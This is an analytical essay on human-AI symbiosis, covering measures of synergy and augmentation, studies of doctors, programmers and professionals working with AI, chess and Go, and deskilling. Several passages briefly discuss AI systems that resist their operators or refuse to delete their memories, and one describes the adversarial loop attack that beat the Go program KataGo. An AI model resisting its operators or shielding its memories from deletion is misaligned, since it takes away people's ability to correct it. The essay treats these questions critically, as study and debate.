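Research on resilient institutions, or on how groups of AIs behave, does not weaken human control of AI and might strengthen it. Handing government to AIs, or building systems that resist their operators or protect their own memories, would weaken that control and be hard to reverse. Zeng and colleagues propose the more convincing order of work, because they want people to shape AI while it can still be corrected. Under their plan, losing control early would ruin the chance of symbiosis.

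### Testing the idea on today's machines

Most of these aims fail the first test of tractability, because two researchers could look at the same future and disagree about whether people had achieved them. If AIs ran every government in 2060, and people were healthy and content but could not dismiss the AIs, one supporter of Yamakawa's plan might call this symbiosis and another might call it captivity. Friederich's aim is easier to judge, since researchers could at least check whether people still had civil rights and working elections. Hendrycks leaves the meaning of wellbeing open, and nobody knows how to count the bits in an identity, so his equation is less exact than it looks.

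The second test requires something researchers can measure now. They can measure how current AIs treat weaker agents, whether AIs report each other's misconduct, and whether a shared history makes them more loyal. A good result would be encouraging but would not settle much, because a system that depends on people's approval may behave differently once it no longer does.

Yamakawa's programme divides easily among psychologists, economists and computer scientists, as the third test requires, but the parts don't add up to the aim. People could understand a superintelligence well and have excellent institutions, and still be at its mercy if nobody had influenced its values.

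Universities can run the simulations, and a chapter of Japan's AI Alignment Network has coordinated some of the work since January 2026 (Yamakawa, 2026, *Greetings on the Establishment of “Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter”*). The proposed treaty between people and AIs is much further off, because no AI has the authority to sign for the others. Existing institutions can do the most about Friederich's concern. For example, a legislature could require companies to show, before they sell a powerful system, that it will not help its operator overthrow the government.

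## The view that there is no single problem here, and the attempts to define one

Sceptics think "human-machine symbiosis" is a label for several separate problems, most of which already have their own researchers and budgets. The best reply is to define one part of symbiosis exactly and see how much of the original aim it captures.

### Aims that conflict

Suppose a user tells her AI system to delete everything it remembers about the past year. Narayanan wants people to be in control, so his system would presumably obey. Hendrycks expects an AI with a personal bond to resist losing its memories. No system can both obey the command and resist it, so a funder who paid for "symbiosis research" without defining it might support two laboratories with opposite goals.

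The vocabulary is just as confused. Tong calls the literature "critically inconsistent" because some authors treat augmented and symbiotic intelligence as the same thing while others insist on distinguishing such terms. Tong argues that the choice of term affects what people build, since a team that thinks it is building an augmented system will put human control first, while one that thinks it is building a symbiotic system may give the AI more autonomy.

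Conflicting aims don't by themselves discredit a field. Doctors try to prolong life and to relieve suffering, and sometimes have to choose between the two, but they mostly agree about who is ill. A brain implant, a coding assistant and a treaty with a superintelligence share no comparable measure of success.

### Whether a machine can benefit

Mutualism requires both parties to benefit. Gupta (2021), an independent researcher, takes this literally in *Modern Machine and Deep Learning Systems* and says that the computer must benefit too. He therefore denies that someone using a messaging app is in a symbiosis with it, since the user does nothing for the app. But he accepts neural networks as candidates, partly because they rely on people for data. A machine can rely on people without benefiting from what they supply, as a car does with petrol. Gupta then applies five criteria, including real-time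 response and a clear division of labour, but none of them is about whether the machine benefits.

It is hard to say how to check whether a machine benefits. If only a being with experiences can benefit, the machine has to be conscious, and there is no agreed test for consciousness. If getting what one wants is enough, a system with goals might qualify, but its developers choose those goals. They could train it to want only to answer email, and each email it answered would then count as a benefit to it. Counting copies would be closer to biology, but by that standard a computer virus benefits whenever it spreads.

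Two researchers who disagree about machine consciousness will also disagree about whether an arrangement is mutualism, and more data about the people or their work won't settle it. The aim then fails the first test of tractability, even if sceptics can't prove that machines cannot benefit. Most engineers avoid the difficulty by asking only whether people gain, which is sensible but treats the machine as a useful tool.

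### Tools and unequal partners

According to Tong, Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, wants designers to stop picturing AI as a teammate and build "supertools" instead. Shneiderman treats automation and human control as separate scales, so adding automation doesn't have to reduce control. A modern digital camera scores highly on both, because it measures the light and steadies the image automatically while the photographer keeps detailed control of the picture. Calling AI a teammate can also blur responsibility. A hospital that calls its dosing software a colleague may find it easier to blame the software for an overdose, although people chose to buy it and follow its advice.

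The camera is an easy case, because the photographer sees each picture at once and can take another. The organiser whose agent was planning a conference couldn't take back the invitations the agent had already sent. Shneiderman could call that bad design, and often he would be right. His view is good advice about what to build, but a system that is called a tool can still do things its user can't undo.

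Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, doubted the partnership for another reason. For *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she filmed pairs of people trying to use a photocopier with a computerised help system. They talked, pointed and misread the instructions. An observer could often see what was going wrong, but the machine could detect only a few things, such as a pressed button. If a mistake set off the right sensor, the machine displayed the next instruction as usual and the misunderstanding continued.

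Today's systems can take in speech, images and long documents, but they still miss much of what the person knows. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had people answer questions from a standard test by chatting with a language model. In more than 300 conversations, the person ended with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had got right in all 50 attempts by itself. The model gave the right answer in only 36 per cent of those conversations. Often the person had asked a slightly different question or left out something essential. The researchers had disabled copy and paste, which made this more likely, but outside a study people often have no written question to paste.

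This inequality is a good reason not to treat the machine as a colleague, but it doesn't rule out symbiosis, which doesn't require mutual understanding. Fig trees, for example, live in symbiosis with the wasps that pollinate them.

### Problems with no end point

In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber of the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished "tame" problems, such as solving an equation, from "wicked" ones, such as reducing street crime. Nobody can state a wicked problem completely in advance, because each proposed solution changes what people think the problem is. Planners have no rule for deciding when the work is finished, so they stop when they run out of time, money or patience. Solutions are better or worse, not true or false. Every serious attempt has lasting consequences, so planners cannot practise first.

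Symbiosis fits this description well. Suppose a city gives every pupil an AI tutor, and test scores rise but pupils write less on their own. Teachers might say the problem is weak writing, parents might say it is screen time, and employers might say that schools still teach skills nobody needs. Each group would want a different remedy, and the city can't repeat the year with the same children to try another.

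But people can make progress on wicked problems. A government can count the children who go hungry and reduce that number without settling what poverty is. Rittel and Webber's argument is a reason not to promise that anyone will *solve* symbiosis, but it doesn't rule out improving something measurable.

### What is left after dividing it up

A sceptic could accept this and still say that symbiosis is not a separate problem, because the work belongs to other fields. Alignment researchers would make systems pursue what people intend, interface designers would help people understand and correct those systems, and labour policymakers would decide who keeps a job and who shares in the gains.

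This division has gaps. The would-be dictator Friederich worries about could have an obedient system with an excellent interface without breaking any labour law, so the list also needs constitutional law. The parts also affect each other. If a hospital's X-ray system is very easy to agree with, its radiologists may get less practice and miss the errors that alignment researchers were relying on them to catch. Each group could meet its own targets while the hospital's diagnoses got worse.

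The sceptic can add medical training to the list, but somebody still has to watch the overall result. Road safety is also divided among car makers, road engineers and the police, and it works as a single field because all of them can count deaths. "Symbiosis" would be a useful heading if it had a shared measure like that. The closest candidate is how well a person and a machine perform together.

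### Synergy and human augmentation as formulas

Give a person and a machine the same decisions, first separately and then together. Let *H* be the percentage that the person gets right alone, *A* the percentage that the machine gets right alone, and *T* the percentage that they get right together. Then

human augmentation = *T* − *H*

synergy = *T* − max(*H*, *A*)

and each is present when the result is above zero. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, use equivalent conditions. Two researchers with the same records would agree on the answer, so the definitions pass the first test.

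Suppose a doctor and a machine each answer yes or no in 100 cases:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor right** | 70 | 10 |
| **Doctor wrong** | 15 | 5 |

The doctor scores 80 out of 100 cases and the machine 85. They disagree on 25 cases. If they keep every answer they agree on, they get 70 cases right, and the rest of their score depends on how they settle the disagreements. They need to settle more than 10 correctly to beat the doctor alone (human augmentation) and more than 15 to beat both the doctor and the machine (synergy). They can't score above 95, because in five cases they agree on the wrong answer.

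If the doctor and the machine settled disagreements by tossing a coin, they would score 82 or 83 on average, which is better than the doctor but worse than the machine. If they always followed the machine, they would score 85. To do better, the doctor has to overrule the machine sometimes, and be right more often than wrong when she does. With eight correct overrides and four mistaken ones, the pair scores 85 + 8 − 4 = 89. Campagner and colleagues proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient for synergy when the machine is more accurate and the pair never changes an answer they agree on.

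A doctor can use a machine's advice sensibly and still do worse than the machine alone. Suppose she accepts the machine's answer in 8 of the 15 cases where only the machine is right, and rejects it in 6 of the 10 where only she is right. She usually follows good advice and ignores bad advice, which researchers call appropriate reliance. But the pair scores 70 + 8 + 6 = 84, one less than the machine alone.

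The ceiling of 95 holds only if the pair keeps its shared answers, and real doctors sometimes change them. In one of the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, doctors reading spinal X-rays corrected 10 of the 14 answers that they and the machine had both got wrong, but abandoned 16 correct answers that they had shared with it. The doctors gave a first answer, saw the machine's, and then answered again, so some of the corrections may have come from looking twice. A fair test would also give the doctor working alone a second look.

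### When the machine is nearly always right

Now give the same doctor a better machine:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor right** | 79 | 1 |
| **Doctor wrong** | 18 | 2 |

The doctor still scores 80, but the machine scores 97. To beat the machine, the pair must settle all 19 disagreements correctly, which would give them 98. One mistake would leave them tied at 97, and a second would put them behind.

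The doctor is as good as before, but the most synergy she could achieve has fallen from 10 points to 1. A one-point gain would also be hard to detect. She can correct the machine in only one case in 100, so a researcher would need about 600 cases to see six correct overrides. Even if she never overruled the machine wrongly, six is the fewest that would pass the usual test of statistical significance.

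Synergy is therefore a poor long-term target, because a better machine can remove it without making anyone worse off. Human augmentation has the opposite weakness. If the doctor just copies the machine, she contributes nothing and the task is in effect automated, but her augmentation is still 97 − 80 = 17 points.

### Why no rule works for every pair

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no general rule for settling disagreements between a person and an AI is safe in every setting. This includes rules a hospital might adopt, such as following whoever is more confident.

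In their model, the person and the machine each estimate the probability that the answer is yes. Both are calibrated, which means that of all the cases to which one of them gives 80 per cent, 80 per cent really are yes. A rule *C* turns the two estimates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, into a yes or a no. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it never scores below the less accurate party, whatever the set of cases. They proved that every reliable rule follows the same party *k* every time:

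*C*(*p*₁, *p*₂) = *p*ₖ rounded to 0 or 1

This holds whenever both estimates lie strictly between 0 and 1, leaving aside ties at exactly one half. Any rule that really uses both parties will therefore do worse than both of them in at least one situation.

Their proof constructs such cases. Here is an example built in the same way, with 34 patients:

| Patients | Condition | Doctor's estimate of illness | Machine's estimate |
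|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | healthy | 80% | 40% |
| 3 | healthy | 40% | 80% |
| 12 | ill | 80% | 100% |
| 12 | ill | 100% | 80% |
| 2 | ill | 100% | 40% |
| 2 | ill | 40% | 100% |

Both are calibrated. For example, the doctor gives 15 patients an 80 per cent chance of being ill, and 12 of them are; of the five given 40 per cent, two are ill. If each says "ill" above 50 per cent, each gets 29 patients right. If they instead follow whoever is more confident, they get every ill patient right, because one of them is always certain. But for each of the six healthy patients, one estimate is 80 per cent and the other is 40. The pair follows the more confident estimate, 80 per cent, and so gets all six wrong, leaving 28 right in total. Averaging the two estimates gives the same result.

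The doctor's 80 per cent is accurate across all the patients who receive it, but not among those the machine gives 40 per cent. Someone who studied both sets of records would learn that in this hospital a patient given 80 by the doctor and 40 by the machine is healthy, and could get all 34 right. In another hospital, the same two numbers could mean that the patient is ill.

The theorem allows one kind of teamwork, in which one party decides and the other intervenes only when completely certain, since being 95 per cent sure isn't enough for a guarantee. For example, a doctor might leave the diagnosis to the machine unless the scan plainly belonged to another patient.

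The theorem is about guarantees, so averaging may still work well in most hospitals. It also covers only yes-or-no decisions made by a fixed rule from the two estimates alone, whereas a doctor can also examine the patient and question the machine. Peng and colleagues say a guarantee is possible if the parties' judgements are independent, as when jurors vote without conferring, or if somebody learns from past cases how the two behave together. They favour learning because nobody can generally ensure independence. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of earlier experiments, tentatively supports this. Explanations from the AI were associated with positive synergy when people also found out whether their answers were right, and with negative synergy when they didn't.

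No single solution to synergy will therefore work for everyone. Separate teams can study separate tasks, as the third test requires, but a team that achieves synergy with chest X-rays has learned little about how to achieve it with contracts.

### Measuring a person's ability with AI

Raw scores can mislead when some people get easier questions than others. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, dealt with this by using item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of questions together. In its simplest form, the probability that someone with ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty *b* is

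1 / (1 + *e*^−(θ − *b*))

Riedl and Weidmann estimated two abilities for each person, θ for working alone and κ for working with AI. For example, someone with θ = 0 and κ = 1.5 would have a 27 per cent chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 1 when working alone, and a 62 per cent chance with AI.

In data from 667 people who answered reasoning questions with and without help from one of two models, GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points and the weaker Llama-3.1-8B by 23. People with low solo ability gained the most, though those with high solo ability still did best overall. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) reports strong statistical evidence that solo ability and the ability to work with AI are distinct. People who were good at working out what others know and think did better with AI, but not alone.

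This is progress on the second test, which requires something measurable now. A designer could use κ to tell whether a new interface helps people work with a model or the people who tried it were cleverer. But κ is specific to a person working with a particular system, so researchers would have to estimate it again when the system changed.

The gains of 29 and 23 points are also human augmentation as defined here, because they compare people who have AI with people who don't. *ChatBench*, which tested the same two models, shows how much the choice of baseline matters. On high-school mathematics, people scored 41 per cent alone and 70 to 73 per cent with GPT-4o. GPT-4o alone scored 85 per cent when it could answer freely, so the pairs showed large augmentation but no synergy. When Chang and colleagues made it answer with a single letter, it scored only about 50 per cent, and the same pairs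 would have counted as synergistic. Researchers who want to claim synergy should therefore compare the pairs with the machine's best performance alone.

Riedl and Rosas agree that a simple comparison with people working alone can't establish synergy, but they define the word differently. They divide the information that a person and a machine carry about the right answer into four parts:

- what only the person provides
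- what only the machine provides
- what both provide
- what appears only when someone combines the two

Suppose the answer is yes exactly when the person's clue matches the machine's. Neither clue helps alone, but together they give the answer. Riedl and Rosas count only this kind of information as synergy. Their main evidence is that people improved even on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone, so they can't simply have copied its usual answer.

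That is good evidence that the conversations added something. Chang and colleagues saw a similar effect on questions that a model nearly always got wrong on its own. In nearly half of the conversations where people ended with the right answer to one of these questions, the model had given it to them, which suggests that their way of asking had helped. Synergy is the most exact term available, but its two definitions can disagree about the same pair. A pair that gains on a few hard questions and loses more on easy ones would have synergy by Riedl and Rosas's definition and none by the formula above.

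### What the definitions leave out

All these measures need questions with known answers, but Licklider's first hope was that computers would help people work out what the question was. An architect who discovers halfway through a drawing that her client hates open-plan kitchens is still working out what to design, so there is no known answer to compare her work with.

The formulas also treat every mistake as equally bad, although a missed cancer is usually worse than a false alarm. Researchers could weight mistakes differently, but someone would have to choose the weights, and a patient might choose differently from an insurer.

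The formulas also don't show who benefits. Suppose a warehouse pairs its workers with a machine that sets their pace. Together they pack more boxes than either could alone, but the workers ruin their backs. The synergy is real, but for the workers the relationship is closer to parasitism than to mutualism. The formulas don't measure the machine's benefit either, if it can have any. Riedl and Rosas found signs that adaptation was one-sided, with only the people adapting to their partner.

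The most serious omission is change over time. A session in the *ChatBench* study took about 25 minutes, while symbiosis is supposed to last. Suppose the doctor who scored 80 alone and 89 with her first machine relies on it for ten years, and her solo score falls to 70. If the pair still scores 89, her human augmentation has risen from 9 points to 19, entirely because she has become a worse doctor. To notice this, researchers would have to compare her solo score with the one from before she had the machine.

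## Whether people still improve the results of strong AI systems

In most experiments, people did better with AI than without it, but the pair did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. If doctors' scores typically vary by 10 points around their average, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

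On average, the pairs beat the person alone by 0.64 (human augmentation) but fell short of the better partner by 0.23 (negative synergy). A manager who cared only about the measured result would usually have done better to find out which partner was stronger and leave the work to that one.

The averages combine tasks with very different results. The human-AI pair did worse than the better partner by 0.27 when the task was to choose from a fixed set of options, but did better by 0.19 when it was to create something, such as a text or an image. The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

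Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. When the person was better, the pair outperformed the person alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. One team ran the same experiment on several tasks with an AI that was 73 per cent accurate. People spotted 55 per cent of fake hotel reviews alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. When classifying birds, they scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

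If that is right, synergy should become rarer as AI improves, because more tasks will move from the second kind to the first. But in over 95 per cent of the systems, a person received the AI's suggestion and then made the final decision, so the experiments mostly tested one way of working together. Only three experiments assigned the person and the machine separate parts of the job in advance. Those pairs did slightly better than either alone, but three experiments are far too few to rely on.

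The way Vaccaro and colleagues selected studies also biases their results against synergy. They needed a score for people alone and a score for AI alone, so they had to leave out any task that neither could do without the other.

### The same pattern with generative AI

The 2024 analysis covered experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used older kinds of AI that sort images or make predictions. The same three researchers have since built an automated version of the analysis for generative AI, which writes text and makes images. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI pairs beat the person alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two partners working alone by 0.35.

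A mostly new set of studies, with much more capable machines, produced the same pattern. The second figure is worse than the 0.23 of 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so the difference doesn't show that synergy has declined. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed the most unusual experiments, the shortfall shrank to 0.20 and remained significant.

One reason for caution is that AI agents found the papers, decided which ones qualified and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and a model from another company agreed with 83 per cent of the decisions about which full papers to include. The analysis also accepts only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so few of the experiments can have used the strongest systems of 2026. Finally, only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone, so most can't show whether the person improved on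 the AI's results.

Pairs that divided the work did better on both measures in the new data. This agrees with the three early experiments, but researchers may have divided the work mainly on tasks that are easy to divide. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over the person alone, whereas in 2024 they had made no significant difference.

Most of these people were also new to the system they worked with. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that experiments should test how people learn to adapt to the AI. Results from the first hour may overestimate or underestimate how well the same person and system would perform together after a year.

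### Product ideas at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most realistic workplace trials. Between May and July 2024, 791 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble each spent a day on real product problems from their own business units. Some worked alone, and others worked in pairs of one researcher and one commercial specialist. About half of each group had a tool built on GPT-4. Expert judges scored everyone's proposals without knowing how people had produced them.

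Pairs of colleagues without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than people working alone without it. Individuals with AI scored 0.37 higher than the same baseline, and pairs with AI scored 0.39 higher. One person with AI therefore did about as well as two people without it, and adding a colleague to a person who already had AI barely raised the average. Colleagues may still have helped to produce exceptional ideas. About 15 per cent of the proposals from pairs with AI ranked in the top tenth, compared with 6 per cent of those from people alone without AI. The share for individuals with AI was not significantly higher than 6 per cent.

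People with AI may also have become worse at choosing between ideas. Everyone wrote five ideas and picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, and people with AI did so about 37 per cent of the time. The final proposals from people with AI were still better, because the AI had improved all five of their ideas.

The trial had no AI-only group, so it can't show whether the professionals improved on what GPT-4 would have proposed by itself. That comparison would have been very informative, because the AI wrote more than three-quarters of the sentences in many participants' proposals. The proposals written with AI were also more than twice as long, and judges may mistake length for thoroughness. The trial is good evidence of human augmentation, but it did not test for synergy.

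### Doctors and language models

Medical researchers have more often measured the AI alone, and the results have been unfavourable to doctors. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All the doctors could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders scored the reasoning as well as the final diagnosis. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent and the others 74, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

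GPT-4 outperformed the doctors, but using it hardly improved their results. Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors did not know how to prompt it well, since the researchers had carefully refined the prompt they used for GPT-4 alone. A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that nobody tested this or any of the other explanations.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by changing how doctors and the AI worked together (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, 2026). They used the same cases and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The doctor and the AI each analysed the case, and the AI then described where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 per cent, and those who gave their own answer first had a final score of 82 per cent, compared with 75 per cent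 without AI.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Human augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | +14 | −4 |
| Classifying birds | 81 | 73 | 90 | +9 | +9 |
| Diagnosis, Goh and colleagues | 74 | 92 | 76 | +2 | −16 |
| Diagnosis, Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75 | 87 | 85 | +10 | −2 |

The redesign removed most of the shortfall, and the remaining 2 points could be chance. This is the best evidence here that engineers can improve collaboration without a better model. But the doctors only caught up with the AI. Those who saw the AI's analysis second scored the 75 per cent before seeing it, so some of their later gain may have come from looking at the case again.

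The AI's second opinion was also less independent than it seemed. In a sample of cases where the doctor answered first, the AI's supposedly separate analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. An AI that has already read the doctor's wrong answer is less useful for catching what the doctor missed.

Other medical studies make the answer much less certain than these two suggest. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered open-ended questions about how to treat patients, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten published studies that met its standards. Only two could be combined to estimate the effect on diagnostic accuracy, and the result was compatible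 with anything from great harm to great benefit. AI improved the quality of medical notes, but about 26 to 36 per cent of them still had factual errors. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which also covered older systems, analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI could help clinicians, but that clinicians working with AI did not outperform the AI alone.

*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) says that such results contradict the "fundamental theorem" of medical informatics. But the theorem, as Charles Friedman wrote it in 2009, claims only that a person with a computer does better than the same person without one. An AI that beats both doesn't contradict the theorem, though it does make the theorem a weak reason to keep a doctor involved.

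Four writers in the medical journal *JAMA* went further in August 2026, arguing that doctors who correct a consistently better AI are likely to make its results worse, and that AI working alone could be ready for some clinical tasks by 2030, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). They cited a comparison in which OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 difficult cases, while 20 doctors did so in 16 per cent of a subset of those cases. Two of the four writers have financial interests in medical AI companies.

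Their argument depends on the tasks in these studies, in which somebody has already examined the patient and written up the case. Doctors had already summarised the history, examination and laboratory results in Goh's cases, so GPT-4 was "alone" only in the last part of the diagnosis. In a clinic, a doctor might notice that the patient winces when he sits down, or that his wife answers all the questions. A fair test would start when the patient walks in, and would record what went wrong as well as the average score.

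### Experienced programmers

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested speed instead of accuracy. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), it recruited 16 programmers to do 246 tasks on large projects they already knew well. METR randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. They took 19 per cent longer with it. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent.

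METR began a second trial with newer tools later in 2025. Programmers who returned from the first trial now appeared to work about 18 per cent faster with AI, and new recruits about 4 per cent faster, though both figures were compatible with no gain. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), METR warned that these numbers were probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back the tasks they most wanted its help with. It had also become hard to time programmers who did other things while several agents ran. METR thought that AI was probably speeding people up more than it had a year earlier, but could no longer say by how much.

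The trials compare programmers who have AI with programmers who don't, so they can't show what the programmer adds. But they do show that people easily misjudge their own gains, and that researchers may soon be unable to measure those gains because nobody will work without AI for comparison. A trial of AI without the programmer would avoid this problem, because it wouldn't require anyone to work without AI.

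### Chess

People who expect human-machine pairs to stay ahead of machines alone often cite chess. Deep Blue, an IBM computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A year later, Kasparov drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in a match where both players could consult a computer. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The computers prevented the calculation mistakes that Kasparov was so good at exploiting.

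In 2005 a website held a "freestyle" chess tournament, open to any mixture of people and computers. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov recounts that teams of people and computers dominated even the strongest chess programs. The winners were two American amateurs with three ordinary computers. They beat grandmasters who also had computers, apparently because they were better at querying their programs and comparing the results. Kasparov concluded that weak players could beat strong ones if they had a better method for working with their computers.

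According to a *JAMA* article, as reported by Medical Economics, chess engines alone had overtaken the best human-engine pairs by 2017. If that date is right, people could still improve an engine's results for about 20 years after a machine beat the world champion, even though they were the weaker players.

The evidence for the start and end of that period is weaker than its fame suggests. A few tournaments with small fields can't separate the person's contribution from that of a faster computer or a better library of openings. Even the engines that entered "alone" had owners who had chosen and prepared the software. To settle the question, someone would have to test the same engine on the same hardware, with and without a human partner, over hundreds of games. In correspondence chess, whose players may use engines, most top games now end in draws, so it is hard to tell from the results how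 much the person or the engine contributes. Chess does show that synergy can last a while and then end, but we can't infer from it how long synergy will last in medicine or law, where the machines are improving faster and the rules are not fixed.

### Go

Frey used the board game Go to argue the opposite in the Taipei Times. He wrote that different strengths bring different blind spots, and that people and machines working together will keep beating either alone when their blind spots do not overlap. His evidence was that in 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program far stronger than any human champion. Pelrine slowly surrounded a group of its stones with a large loop while distracting it elsewhere. A moderately good human player would have seen the danger, but the program did not react until it was too late.

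Researchers had trained another program to search for ways to beat KataGo. That program found this weakness, and Pelrine learned the method from its games.

Defences had not fixed this weakness by 2024. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three: training the program on positions of this kind, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and giving it a different neural network design. Some of these stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same loop.

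A person who knows about the loop could therefore still help KataGo by watching for it and taking over when it appears. The theorem on combining judgements permits this kind of teamwork. In ordinary games the person should not intervene. The help is useful when an opponent is looking for weaknesses, as a fraudster or a hacker would be. Frey is right that a very strong system can have a weakness, but his conclusion holds only if the person knows where the weakness is and does not intervene otherwise.

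### AI research in 2026

AI research is the hardest case to judge because the companies that do the most of it also publish the figures. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully had needed human intervention.

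That suggests people still contribute a lot, but an intervention could be anything from suggesting a new idea to supplying a forgotten password. It would help to know how many of those tasks the agents would have completed without help.

Anthropic gave a different measure in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development. It estimated that its model Claude, under human supervision, "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings. Even an accurate figure would not show whether the results improved when Claude led. METR's first trial also makes it hard to rely much on anyone's impression of how much AI is helping.

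Independent evidence is scarce. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, with an OpenAI model, had much the same outcome. Two papers are a small sample, and people who have already answered a question may judge a different answer harshly. Still, the agents succeeded at the engineering, which is the easiest part to check, but failed at judging what counted as a good result.

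Someone also has to review what the agents produce. A computer can check the formal proofs among OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts, but a person has to read the others. Most research on AI has nothing like a formal proof, so a person has to spend time checking each extra result. People may then remain necessary as reviewers while also limiting how fast the work goes, which is a much less attractive partnership than the one Licklider described.

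### The cyborg period

In *Cyborg Periods*, Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar (2023) described these changes as three periods that apply to any kind of work: a human period, when people do best without AI; a cyborg period, when people and AI do best together; and an AI period, when people no longer improve the result. Different kinds of work pass through these periods at different times. Chess, for example, entered its AI period when most office work had barely entered its cyborg period.

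Suppose a company has $1,000 to spend on translating a manual. In the human period, it should spend everything on translators, and in the AI period, everything on computing. In the cyborg period, it should spend something on each, even if either became ten times as expensive. The AI period has begun when moving a dollar from computing to translators would make the manual worse.

This accounts for cost, which the formula for synergy leaves out. A translator might still catch a few errors, but the company might catch more by spending the same money on running the AI again. She would then have lost her place in the process even though she was still improving the text.

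Adding a person can make a good system's results worse unless the system can identify bad advice and ignore it. Suppose an AI makes one mistake in 1,000 cases. A reviewer catches it but wrongly overrules three correct answers, so the number of errors rises from one to three. Her work is worthwhile only if the mistake she caught was worse than her three combined, which is quite possible if it would have killed somebody.

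The clearest sign that the cyborg period is ending would come from cases in which people overrule the machine. A hospital, for example, could record each time a doctor does this and check later who was right. If these corrections start to do harm more often than they help, and the harm is as serious as the help, then doctors have stopped improving that decision. The hospital would also have to check some cases in which the doctor and the machine agreed, because checking only disagreements would miss the mistakes they both made.

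One experiment would not be enough to show that people no longer improve an AI's results, because Everett and colleagues got a much better result than Goh and colleagues just by using a better procedure. Researchers should give people training, feedback and a sensible division of the work with the AI, then compare their joint results with those of the AI working alone at its best settings. If several well-designed pairs of people and AI fail to beat the AI alone, on cases that include rare emergencies and deliberate attempts to fool it, people have probably stopped adding skill to that task.

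People would still have to tell a strong AI system what they want. If a patient prefers a shorter life at home to a longer one in hospital, the system needs that information, however good its diagnoses are. Her preferences would therefore be part of the work even in the AI period, but they don't create a role for her doctor.

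## Whether the dependence stays mutual

Researchers have begun to test whether people who work with AI lose the ability to work without it.

### Doctors on the days without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The system switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

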